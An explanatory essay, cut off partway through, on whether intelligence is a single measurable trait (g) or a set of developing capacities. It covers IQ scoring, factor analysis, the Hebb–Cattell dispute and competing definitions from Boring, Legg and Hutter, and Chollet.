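# Is intelligence a single measurable trait or a set of developing computational capacities?

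## What the dispute is about

In psychology, intelligence means the abilities people use to reason, learn from experience, solve problems and understand complex ideas. Psychologists have tested it for more than a century and still disagree about what the tests measure. Both sides accept that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some researchers take this as a sign of a single trait, which people have to different degrees, like height, and which genes influence. Others think a single score only summarises many capacities, such as holding a list in memory or drawing an inference, that a learning brain builds over time.

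Suppose a 30-year-old woman takes a standard intelligence test. Compared with other people her age, she scores 122 on vocabulary, 108 on finding the missing piece of a pattern and 94 on matching symbols at speed. The examiner combines these into an overall score of about 110. Each of the three scores measures something she can do. It is much less obvious what the overall score measures, if it measures anything about her at all.

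### How psychologists make an IQ score

Intelligence tests use fairly ordinary tasks. Typical examples are explaining what words mean, completing a series of pictures, and picking out the word that does not belong with the rest. These examples come from *Intelligence* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), a survey that the American Psychological Association commissioned after a public row over the book *The Bell Curve*. The scorer converts the total to a scale on which the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About 95 per cent of people score between 70 and 130.

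The comparison is always with people of the same age, so an IQ is a place in a queue and not an amount of anything. A six-year-old and an eighteen-year-old can both score 100, although the older one knows far more and reasons far better. A child whose IQ does not budge for ten years may have been learning at a great rate the whole time, along with everyone else. (The "Q" stands for quotient, after an older method that divided a child's mental age by the child's real age. Vernon (1975), in *Heredity and Environment in the Growth and Decline of Intelligence*, gives the case of a twelve-year-old who thinks like an average six-year-old and so has a quotient of 50 per cent. Testers have since dropped the method.)

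Nearly all the evidence in the dispute comes as variances and correlations. Variance measures how much people differ: take each person's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. On the IQ scale the standard deviation is 15, so the variance is 15 squared, or 225. A correlation, written *r*, measures how well one set of scores predicts another, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction). Neisser and colleagues report a correlation of about .50 between IQ and school grades. Squaring that gives .25, so IQ predicts a quarter of the variance in grades. For a child with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, the best guess is grades half a standard deviation above average. That guess is imprecise, because the standard deviation of grades among children with the same IQ is still about 87 per cent of that among children in general.

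The English psychologist Charles Spearman applied this kind of arithmetic to children's school marks in 1904. He found that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) recounts. Psychologists now use the term positive manifold for the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests, a pattern found in many test batteries and cultures. Researchers use factor analysis to extract the general factor, or *g*, the statistical dimension that best summarises what the tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one well-chosen weighted total can typically capture 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores. Roughly half the variance lies outside *g*, which is why uneven profiles like the one above are common.

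### One trait or many capacities

On the first view, *g* is a cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes how others went from there to seeing it as a unitary, innate source of the differences in people's scores. Vocabulary and pattern puzzles seem to have little in common, yet scores on them rise together, and a single property that affects both would explain this. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), who favour a rival account in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this one with several mediocre thermometers in different places, whose readings roughly agree because temperature affects them all. Specialists in mental measurement call this sort of factor reflective.

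On the second view *g* is formative, meaning that it summarises the scores but does not cause them, just as a price index summarises rises in bread prices and rent without causing them. The correlations between capacities then need another explanation, and there are many candidates. Different tests may draw on some of the same small mental processes, or schooling may raise several abilities together. Van der Maas and colleagues add that capacities may help each other grow, as a child's language and thinking do.

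Trait theorists have to say what the trait is, and van der Maas and colleagues point out that no hypothesis about its origin has gained acceptance in a century. Those who think intelligence is a set of many capacities have to explain why the correlations between abilities are positive almost everywhere, when separate abilities could just as well have been unrelated or have traded off against each other.

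Some theories fall between these two positions. In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone rejected a single general ability and proposed seven "primary" ones. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (2025) lists these as verbal comprehension, verbal fluency, number, perceptual speed, inductive reasoning, memory and spatial visualisation. Later researchers combined the two ideas. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model has *g* at the top, a handful of broad abilities such as memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

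The hierarchy leaves open what *g* is. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) calls the existence of *g* "largely undisputed", which is fair as a claim about the statistics. But Neisser and colleagues had already noted that such a hierarchy only reflects the correlation between performance on different tests. It is consistent with a common cause but does not prove one. Two psychologists can agree on every number in the model and still disagree about whether *g* measures a single underlying property, as a thermometer does, or summarizes many separate ones, as a price index does.

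### Fluid and crystallised ability, and where the idea came from

Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised, come up often. Fluid ability is reasoning about new problems without relying on previous knowledge, and crystallised ability is using knowledge acquired through experience and education. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) defines them similarly. The woman relies mainly on fluid ability to solve the pattern puzzles and on crystallised ability for vocabulary.

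The two seem to age differently. Vernon reports that scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of sixty pattern puzzles, peak in the twenties and fall to the level of an average ten-year-old by the age of sixty, while verbal comprehension tends to rise into the fifties. But most such comparisons test different people at each age, and Vernon warned that the older group had usually had less schooling, so some of the drop may not be due to ageing.

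Textbooks credit the distinction to Raymond Cattell, a British-born psychologist who worked in the United States. Brown (2016) examined the surviving letters for *Hebb and Cattell* and instead credits Donald Hebb, a Canadian who came to the idea by testing people after brain surgery. One patient, R.M., lost much of his right temporal lobe at 22. At 30 he scored about one and a half standard deviations above average on language tests, but below average on several non-verbal tests, and he failed another completely. An overall score would have hidden the gap between his verbal and non-verbal abilities. Hebb concluded that for such patients it was "meaningless" to speak of intelligence as an entity that is present or absent, but he allowed that a general level was a useful notion for growing children, whose abilities mature at about the same rate.

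In September 1941, Hebb proposed to the American Psychological Association that intellectual development includes both (A) "direct intellectual power, by neural maturation", and (B) lasting changes in how a person sees things and approaches problems. A peaks around the start of adolescence and then slowly declines. B is a product of A but can remain after A declines, so an adult can lose some intellectual power and keep a large store of solutions.

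Cattell spoke at the same meeting and discussed the matter with Hebb. On 22 September he sent Hebb two typed pages about "fluid" and "crystallised" ability. He compared crystallised ability to a dead coral formation that shows the limits of the living process that made it. Hebb replied the next day that the hypothesis "duplicates my own, in other wording". After some awkward correspondence, which Hebb's head of department joined, Cattell conceded that Hebb had explicitly stated about two thirds of the hypothesis. He printed an acknowledgement of this in 1943 that included the word "independently", and later in life he still maintained that the two men had reached the same position separately.

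Brown concludes that Cattell took over Hebb's idea and renamed it, and *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* (2022) uses the word "appropriated". The letters confirm that Hebb had the idea first. But Cattell did more than change the labels, because he identified the first factor with *g* in children. Hebb urged him to stress this point, since until they talked Hebb had found no way to reconcile *g* with the clinical cases. John Horn, Cattell's student, also distinguished Hebb's A, a physiological potential that no test of behaviour could measure, from fluid ability, which had definite tests. That fairly describes what A came to mean, but it fits the 1942 version badly, since Hebb was then writing of "present intellectual power", which a person has more or less of on a given day.

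### Three questions inside "how much is inherited?"

The later meaning became the standard one. Vernon, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, explained Intelligence A as the genetic basis for intellectual growth and Intelligence B as the ability a child or adult has at present. Good genes help, but ability does not develop without a suitable environment, and A can be observed only through ability that has already developed. Vernon therefore held that A cannot be measured directly and that IQ tests do not measure it. Elsewhere he added Intelligence C, the part of B that a particular test samples.

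The gap between B and C can be wide. Neisser and colleagues describe a study in which Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns. The Zambian children did better with wire, which they were used to, the English children did better with pencil and paper, and the two groups did equally well with clay. Someone who had only the pencil-and-paper results would have wrongly concluded that the English children were better at reproducing patterns in general.

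With the three letters in hand, the familiar question about inheritance comes apart:

- Asked of A, it is empty. If A means inborn potential, then all of it is inborn, by definition, and no study could find otherwise.
- Asked of B, it is a real question about development: how far do differences in people's grown abilities go with differences in their genes, given the homes and schools they had? The answer can change when the homes and schools change.
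- Asked of C, it concerns scores on one test in one population. This is the only version that researchers can compute directly, and the usual figure, heritability, belongs here.

In much of the public argument, people treat an answer to the third question as an answer to the first. Inferring B from C requires assuming that the test samples people's abilities fairly. Inferring A from B requires much more, because people with equal innate potential can develop different abilities, just as equally good seeds can grow into plants of different heights.

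### Why people differ, and how a mind works

A second confusion throughout the subject is between why some people do better than others and how anyone does the task at all. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with chess. Hours of practice may explain much of the gap between strong and weak players, but they explain almost nothing about how a player finds a move. In 1957 the American psychologist Lee Cronbach complained that psychology had split into two disciplines along this line, and they have not moved much closer since.

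The general factor, *g*, belongs to the first question. Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. If an epidemic killed everyone but you, the heritability of height would vanish, because there would be no differences left to calculate it from, but your height would not change. Similarly, you could still reason and remember, but there would be no positive correlations among mental tests (the "positive manifold") and no *g*. Arthur Jensen, the best-known modern defender of *g*, wrote in 1998 that *g* "is not a mental or cognitive process" and reflects only differences among people. Borsboom and colleagues add that Jensen did not always hold to this view, since in later interviews he described an individual's *g* as a cause of that person's success at work.

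Test scores can correlate differently across people than within one person over time, so the structure of differences between people may not describe how an individual mind is organized. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of correlation in 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties, who did nine tasks of speed and memory on about a hundred separate days. They used an index, with a maximum of 3, of how evenly all nine tasks share in one common dimension. The index was 2.93 for differences between people and averaged 1.06 for one person's day-to-day changes, after removing the slow gains from practice. For almost every task, using the between-person correlations to predict a person's score from that day's other eight scores was no more accurate than guessing that person's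 own average.

A defender of the single trait could reasonably reply that a stable trait would not change from day to day. It could explain differences between people without contributing to anyone's daily swings, which may come from sleep or mood. The study therefore does not refute the trait, but it does show that researchers cannot infer the structure of one person's mind from differences between people.

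Growth over years is a harder case for that reply, since a trait that drives development ought to show up there. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, tested 313 children in Cyprus three times, a year apart. The children's standing on *g* was steady, with a correlation of .71 across the two years. But in all four areas tested, from attention to deductive reasoning, the correlation between their first-year and second-year gains was close to zero. Each gain carries the measurement error of two tests, which by itself lowers such correlations. Even so, a strong and stable *g* gave the researchers very little information about how any given child was developing.

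Researchers who take up the second question often describe the brain as a computational system. They mean that the brain can be explained by the information it takes in, stores and transforms, and by the procedures it uses to do so. To explain how someone remembers a phone number, for example, they would describe what the brain holds, how long it holds it, and how it keeps the digits in order. This description does not imply that the brain works like a desktop computer, and it leaves open how far genes or learning set up the procedures.

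## Arguments over how to define intelligence

Why people differ and how a mind works are separate questions, but both depend on what the word "intelligence" covers. The definition also determines what can count as evidence. Suppose two ten-year-olds, Ruth and Nina, each solve thirty of forty number puzzles. Ruth has practised similar puzzles every weekend for a year, and Nina has never seen one. If intelligence is skill at such puzzles, the girls are equal. If it is the ability to learn, Nina is probably ahead. If it is the ability to handle new problems, Ruth's score is hardly evidence, because the puzzles were not new to her.

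### What the experts answered

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists to define intelligence, and they disagreed. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints definitions by several psychologists of that generation. Lewis Terman, who adapted a French test for American children, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly. Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations. V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person already has, so his definition would give Ruth credit for her weekends of practice, while Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" would not. Legg and Hutter object that Terman's definition only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking, and they ask whether Henmon's would make a library intelligent.

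In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence and received two dozen definitions, according to Gignac and Szodorai's *Defining intelligence* (2024), though the experts agreed more than that number suggests. Fifty-two professors later signed a single definition, which lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Gignac and Szodorai object that this definition gives examples of intelligence instead of a concept. It also provides no way to compare a child who reasons well but learns slowly with one who learns quickly but reasons poorly, and it is equally consistent with a single trait that has many effects and with a collection of capacities.

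### "What the tests test"

In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked intelligence testing in *The New Republic*. In his article *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he asked readers to imagine a committee told to devise an athletic test that would take no more than an hour, suit large numbers of men, and measure each man's true athletic capacity for his whole career. Lippmann thought this was no more ambitious than what intelligence testers were promising.

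The psychologist Edwin Boring proposed a much narrower definition in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people now mostly quote it as a joke. He would have preferred a more technical word than "intelligence." After the First World War, army testers alarmed the public by announcing that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen. On Boring's definition, this meant only that people stop improving on these tests at about that age. Their skill and knowledge keep growing, and even some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests.

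Boring did not stay within the definition, though. He went on to write that when a tester adds up the separate tests, the special abilities should cancel out and leave a "common factor", which he compared to power in physics. A special ability is like a machine, and it needs power to run. That is a much larger claim, because power drives machines, whereas a definition by test scores leaves open whether anything drives the scores. Boring's arithmetic also flattered the common factor. He read a correlation of 60 per cent between intelligence and some capacity as meaning that the capacity was 60 per cent intelligence. Squaring .60 gives 36 per cent of the variance. (On inheritance he was more careful. Whoever said that a low scorer had only his ancestors to blame was, Boring wrote, not stating an established fact.)

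Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that defining intelligence as what intelligence tests measure leaves out infants, animals and anyone who cannot communicate well enough to take a test, however capable they are. Chen also raises the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores of 5 to 25 points a generation over the twentieth century. The definition implies that people became that much more intelligent, which many psychologists do not believe.

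Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom nevertheless defended Boring in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), using an argument that Boring did not have. It starts from mutualism, the theory that mental capacities correlate because they help one another grow. If mutualism is right, there is no hidden common cause for the tests to detect, and the general factor is an index that researchers compute from the scores. What an index measures depends entirely on what goes into it, so if people insist on talking about "measuring intelligence", intelligence can only be what the tests measure. The argument depends on mutualism, or something like it, being true. If a common cause does produce the correlations, intelligence could be that cause, and a test could measure it well or badly.

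### Why an index cannot be a cause

A reflective factor causes the scores, as temperature causes thermometer readings, while a formative factor only summarises them, as a price index summarises prices. The two are calculated differently.

In a reflective model, each person's score on a test is the test's loading multiplied by that person's *g*, plus something specific to the test. If two tests have loadings of .8 and .6, and *g* is all they share, the correlation between them should be .8 × .6, or .48. Among people with the same *g*, scores on the two tests should be uncorrelated, just as thermometer readings at a fixed temperature differ only because of each thermometer's own errors. In a formative model, the researcher multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds up the results. This calculation doesn't imply that the scores correlate or explain why they might.

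A common cause and an index also respond differently to interventions. Heating a room raises the reading on every thermometer in it, whereas doubling the price of bread raises a cost-of-living index without changing the rent. Likewise, if *g* is a common cause, raising it should improve both vocabulary and pattern-puzzle scores, whereas a child who only memorises word lists should raise the total without doing better on the puzzles. A replacement thermometer still measures temperature, but removing rent from the index changes what it measures. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept this for intelligence, and are even willing to add the number of books a person owns to the index. In their view, no weighting of the tests is uniquely correct, and the best one is whichever best predicts what people want to predict.

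An index therefore cannot cause the scores it summarises. It changes only when one or more of its ingredients change, so explaining someone's good results on two tests by her high *g* would be circular. An index can still predict things, as a price index predicts wage claims. An IQ score can even have effects, as when a school admits a child because of it, but the cause is then the school's decision about the score. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom also conclude that searching for the brain area or gene "for *g*" would be as fruitless as searching for the place in the body where health is located. They make an exception for components such as working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, which may well have a brain basis of their own.

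The correlations between test scores can fit both models, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Researchers can train one capacity and see whether the others improve. They could also look for a way to identify the common cause without using test scores, as physicists did for temperature when they explained it by the motion of molecules. Trait theorists add that very different test batteries give much the same *g*, as different thermometers would when measuring the same temperature.

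### Reaching new goals

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. They specify "maximal" to distinguish what people can do from what they usually do, citing a correlation of only about .45 between measured intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. They specify "novel" to separate intelligence from expertise. In their version for testing, the goal is a standardised task with objectively correct answers, and ideally the person does not know in advance what type of question to expect.

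By that standard, Nina's thirty correct answers are good evidence and Ruth's are not. But the standard is stricter than the one existing IQ tests follow. To illustrate objective scoring, Gignac and Szodorai describe a multiple-choice question on the meaning of "ambiguous", and somebody who answers it correctly has usually met the word before. Either vocabulary tests measure something other than intelligence, or "novel" must include remembering a word in a new setting. A trait theorist could reasonably say that a large vocabulary is a sign of past success with new words. But that makes vocabulary indirect evidence, and children who have heard fewer words will look less intelligent than they are.

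### Reward across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs and machines. They started from about 70 informal definitions, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts on an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads, keeping the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

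Legg and Hutter then turn the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which means a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
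- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments carry the most weight. An environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one of 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192. An agent that collects 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one therefore gets a total of 0.1, while an agent that fails the simple one and masters the complex one gets about 0.0001. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

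They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. A longer formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next. Test-makers mark 58 wrong because they expect an intelligent person to choose the simpler rule. An agent that chooses simpler rules will tend to succeed where the weights are large.

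Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they were offering a definition and not a test. Two other problems are more serious. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost wholly on the few at or below 100. The other problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but because K is in the exponent, a change of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

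Hutter himself helped to show how much the scores can depend on the reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that for any rule of behaviour a computer could follow, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which that rule scores close to the maximum. The machine gives enormous weight to one environment, in which an agent that ever departs from the rule receives no reward from then on. On the same machine, an agent that the original theory treats as ideal can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Such machines are contrived, and a sensible one may give sensible rankings, but somebody has to decide what counts as sensible because the formula does not define it.

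Υ is an index, a weighted total with the weights fixed in advance. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence as the *effect* of capacities such as reasoning and planning, so a high Υ is not evidence that a single property produced it. An agent could get a high score with one learning mechanism or with many special-purpose ones.

### Learning efficiently

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system learns new skills across a given range of tasks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, sees skill as the output of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He thinks performance scores don't measure intelligence, because a system can perform well given enough practice. His measure also accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it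 has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have foreseen, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

An examiner comparing Ruth and Nina would therefore need to know how many hours each girl has practised and what each knew beforehand, as well as the score of thirty out of forty. This is difficult to establish with children, whose relevant experience includes every conversation and board game since birth, and ordinary IQ tests do not attempt it. Legg and Hutter describe an alternative, the "dynamic" test, in which the examiner teaches during the session and observes how quickly the person improves. Such tests cost more and give the examiner more chances to influence the result. Prior experience is easier to account for when the test uses unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*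 describes counting how many actions a player needs to finish a level and comparing this with a human baseline.

Gignac and Szodorai object that learning is only one of many dimensions of human intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, is milder. It questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but says it is hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it. The objection has some force, since a mathematician who has stopped learning new fields can still produce a difficult proof, and most people would call that intelligent. Chollet could answer that the proof was new and that finding it meant acquiring a skill. But "skill acquisition" would then include most reasoning, which would make the definition less specific.

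### Whether the tests measure what people mean by the word

The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin argued in 1974 that *g* is not a reliable measure of what people mean when they call someone intelligent. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) describes their work as the last major one in the philosophy of science on how to interpret IQ tests. Block and Dworkin argued that even a test of pure reasoning may partly measure ambition, patience or skill at taking tests. If so, high scorers' success in later life is weak evidence that the test measures intelligence, because ambitious and patient people would do well anyway.

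How much this matters again depends on the definition. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as a maximal capacity, so in their view a clever child who gives up early gets a score that is too low. Devin Sanchez Curry, also a philosopher, thinks perseverance can be part of intelligence, since solving problems better than other people takes "grit as well as wit". Curry defines intelligence as being comparatively good at solving the intellectual problems that whoever is judging considers worth solving.

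Research in Usenge, Kenya, supports Curry's claim that these judgements vary. Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested how well children there knew and could apply herbal remedies, an important skill where more than 95 per cent of children have parasitic illnesses. Curry reports that this knowledge was unrelated to the children's scores on fluid ability, and that children who had more of it tended to score lower on English vocabulary. Many families did not much value Western schooling, and some people would not take a studious child as an apprentice. The same child could seem bright to a school examiner and rather dull at home.

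This is good evidence that IQ tests do not capture everything that people everywhere mean by intelligence, but it does not show that the tests measure nothing. People once called whales fish, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish because it was more useful to them. Chen takes this example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition may depart from ordinary usage if it still covers most of the old cases and leads to general laws. Psychologists may narrow "intelligence" in the same way, but they should not then let parents think that a low score in the narrow sense means low intelligence in the broad sense.

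### Whether *g* is a thing

Critics of *g*, most famously the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, have accused its defenders of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, separates *g* as a summary of correlations from *g* as a general ability that researchers propose to explain the scores. The charge of reification is fair when somebody offers the summary as proof of the ability, but not when a researcher proposes a cause and then looks for it, as Arthur Jensen did when he suggested that intelligence is the rate at which the brain's electrical activity oscillates. Jensen's idea turned out to be wrong. According to Curry (2021), in *g as bridge model*, brain-imaging research found no straightforward link between faster brainwaves and greater processing power.

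Serpico also argues that general intelligence is not a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone draws its boundaries, as gold does. Kinds usually involve a set of properties that occur together, whereas the standard model treats intelligence as one quantity that people have to different degrees. Serpico compares intelligence to low mood, which can be a symptom of depression but is not itself a disorder. He suspects that researchers are drawn to the idea of a kind because of "folk essentialism", the habit of explaining what living things do by a hidden inner nature fixed before birth. He also considers a looser definition, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together, but finds difficulties with it too. He concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind.

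Serpico's argument succeeds against the idea of an inner essence of cleverness, but it is much weaker against the simpler claim that intelligence is a trait. Height is also a single quantity that varies by degrees, so by the same reasoning it is not a natural kind, yet people undoubtedly have heights. However, anyone can check a person's height with a tape measure, without comparing that person to a population, while trait theorists have no equivalent way to measure *g*.

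Working memory looks like the best candidate. Its capacity correlates between .6 and .8 with fluid ability. But Curry points out that it correlates less with *g* as a whole, between .3 and .6, and that psychologists can measure one person's memory capacity on a scale with a true zero, while *g* only places the person above or below others. Curry concludes that *g* is a poor model of both the brain's mechanisms and what people mean by "smart". He still thinks it is useful as a "bridge model", one that describes how two things are related and omits the features of each that are irrelevant to the other. As a rough parallel, a car's fuel consumption connects the engine to what drivers want from a car, although it describes the engine badly and covers only a little of what drivers want.

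The proposal explains why calling people smart can predict what they will do even if no single part of the brain makes them smart. It also predicts that *g* should correlate with success in life better than any direct measure of a mental mechanism does, but nearly everyone else predicts the same. Trait theorists expect it because they think *g* causes success in many fields, and those who regard *g* as an index expect it because a broad total samples more of the abilities that success requires. Curry has therefore given *g* a reasonable role, but has not yet found a way to distinguish this account from the view that *g* is an index.

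### The comparison with gravity

Detterman, Ian Deary and other defenders of intelligence research answer demands for a definition by arguing that scientists can measure and use a quantity long before they understand it, as they did with gravity. Isaac Newton could calculate the pull between the Earth and the Moon in 1687, but he admitted that he did not know what produced it. Physicists needed such laws before they could develop an agreed account of what gravity is.

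This is a convincing answer to people who want the definition before the research. *Intelligence: Pre-Theory and Post-Theory* (2014) warns against a similar mistake, confusing the concept researchers start with and the one a theory gives them at the end. However, measuring first does not always lead to laws. Chen recounts Carnap's recollection that some psychologists defined a quantity by an exact description of tests, hoped to find laws connecting it with other things, and dropped it when they found none. IQ has been more successful, since it predicts school grades and much else. But a correlation of .50 with grades in one school system falls far short of Newton's law, which covers apples, tides and planets with the same equation. Newton's law also applies to any two bodies on their own, whereas a person's IQ is defined only by comparison with other people of the same age.

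IQ's success at prediction does not show whether it measures a single cause or summarizes several things, since price indexes are also measurable and useful but have no single property behind them. The same problem applies to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which argues that its formula measures intelligence if intelligence is a natural kind, and otherwise still measures a real physical quantity that helps explain things. The time a person takes to run 100 metres is also a real physical quantity, but Chen uses it as an example of a definition that is exact and simple yet inadequate, because it is too far from anything people mean by "intelligence".

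### What a workable definition has to do

Researchers can work with an imperfect definition of intelligence, but it has to let them find out when they are wrong. Such a definition must meet at least four requirements. It must specify whom or what it applies to, because a measure that ranks people against others of their age has no meaning for a dog or a computer program. It must specify what counts as more or less intelligence. It must distinguish intelligence from the tests used to measure it. And it must make clear whether intelligence is what someone can do now or how well they can learn.

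| Definition | Applies to | More intelligent means | Separate from its tests? | Present skill or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boring | People able to take the tests | A higher score | No | Present skill |
| Gignac and Szodorai | People, with a parallel version for machines | Greater capacity to reach new goals | Yes | Present skill, on new problems |
| Legg and Hutter | Any agent | More expected reward, mostly in simple environments | Yes, but nobody can compute it exactly | Both, since reward depends on learning |
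| Chollet | Any system, over a stated range of tasks | More skill from the same knowledge and practice | Yes | Learning |
| Curry | People, as others judge them | Being better than others at problems the judge values | Yes | Whichever the judge values |

Boring's definition fails the third requirement, which Legg and Hutter give a good reason to insist on. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passes them all, and it would count as random. Similarly, researchers have built programs that solve IQ test items and do little else. Without a definition of intelligence that is independent of the score, we would have to accept such a program as intelligent rather than conclude that the test has failed.

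A single word may not be able to meet the last requirement. Carnap found that people who argued about "probability" often meant different things by it. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often an event happens in the long run. He gave each concept its own name and argued that no broader concept covered both. Psychologists could do the same with present skill and the ability to learn. They would then need separate evidence about how general each one is and how closely differences in it follow genetic differences. Ruth and Nina would have equal present skill but probably unequal ability to learn, and their scores of thirty out of forty would measure only their present skill.

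## What correlations among tests show

Charles Spearman's evidence for a single mental trait was a table of correlations, and much of the later evidence is of the same kind. In his 1904 table, children's marks in classics correlated .83 with their marks in French and .70 with those in mathematics. Even marks in music and mathematics correlated .51. Spearman's explanation, that a single trait affects performance in every subject, is the easiest introduction to factor analysis.

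### How factor analysis works

Spearman's model is a reflective one, in which *g* helps to cause every score:

score = loading × *g* + a part specific to the test

The loading is how strongly the test is related to *g*. The specific part includes any special skill the test requires, plus luck on the day. Spearman assumed that the specific parts of different tests are uncorrelated, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

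Suppose vocabulary has a loading of .8, pattern puzzles .7 and remembering strings of digits .6. The model then implies these correlations:

- vocabulary and patterns: .8 × .7 = .56
- vocabulary and digits: .8 × .6 = .48
- patterns and digits: .7 × .6 = .42

Researchers can see the correlations but not the loadings, so they have to calculate the loadings from the correlations. This is easy with three tests. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations together and dividing by the remaining one gives the square of its loading. Here .56 × .48 ÷ .42 = .64, so the loading is .8. The squared loading is also the share of the variance in vocabulary scores that is associated with *g*. For the three tests the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about 50 per cent on average. People are referring to this average when they say that *g* "explains" half the variance.

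It takes at least four tests to show that the model is wrong, since almost any three positive correlations will fit some set of loadings. A fourth test with a loading of .5 should correlate .40 with vocabulary, .35 with patterns and .30 with digits. The vocabulary–digits correlation times the patterns–fourth correlation (.48 × .35) should then equal the vocabulary–fourth correlation times the patterns–digits correlation (.40 × .42), and both products are .168. Spearman checked his tables for such matches. His early data fitted well enough, but larger and more varied sets of tests did not. In the essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the original theory "about as refuted as a statistical hypothesis gets". The theory failed in claiming that tests share nothing except *g*. Two verbal tests, for instance, usually correlate more than their loadings on *g* would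 allow.

The apparent size of *g* also depends on the method used to estimate it. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, warns against principal components analysis, a popular shortcut that does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. For the three tests above, it would attribute 66 per cent of the variance, rather than 50, to the leading component. The range of 40 to 60 per cent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is for a component of this type, so it is somewhat high.

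### The evidence for a single trait

The positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different cognitive tests to correlate positively, is among the most dependable findings in psychology. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the psychologist John Carroll's reanalysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had reported finding no general factor. In every study the tests correlated positively, and a general component accounted for about 40 per cent of the differences in performance, sometimes more.

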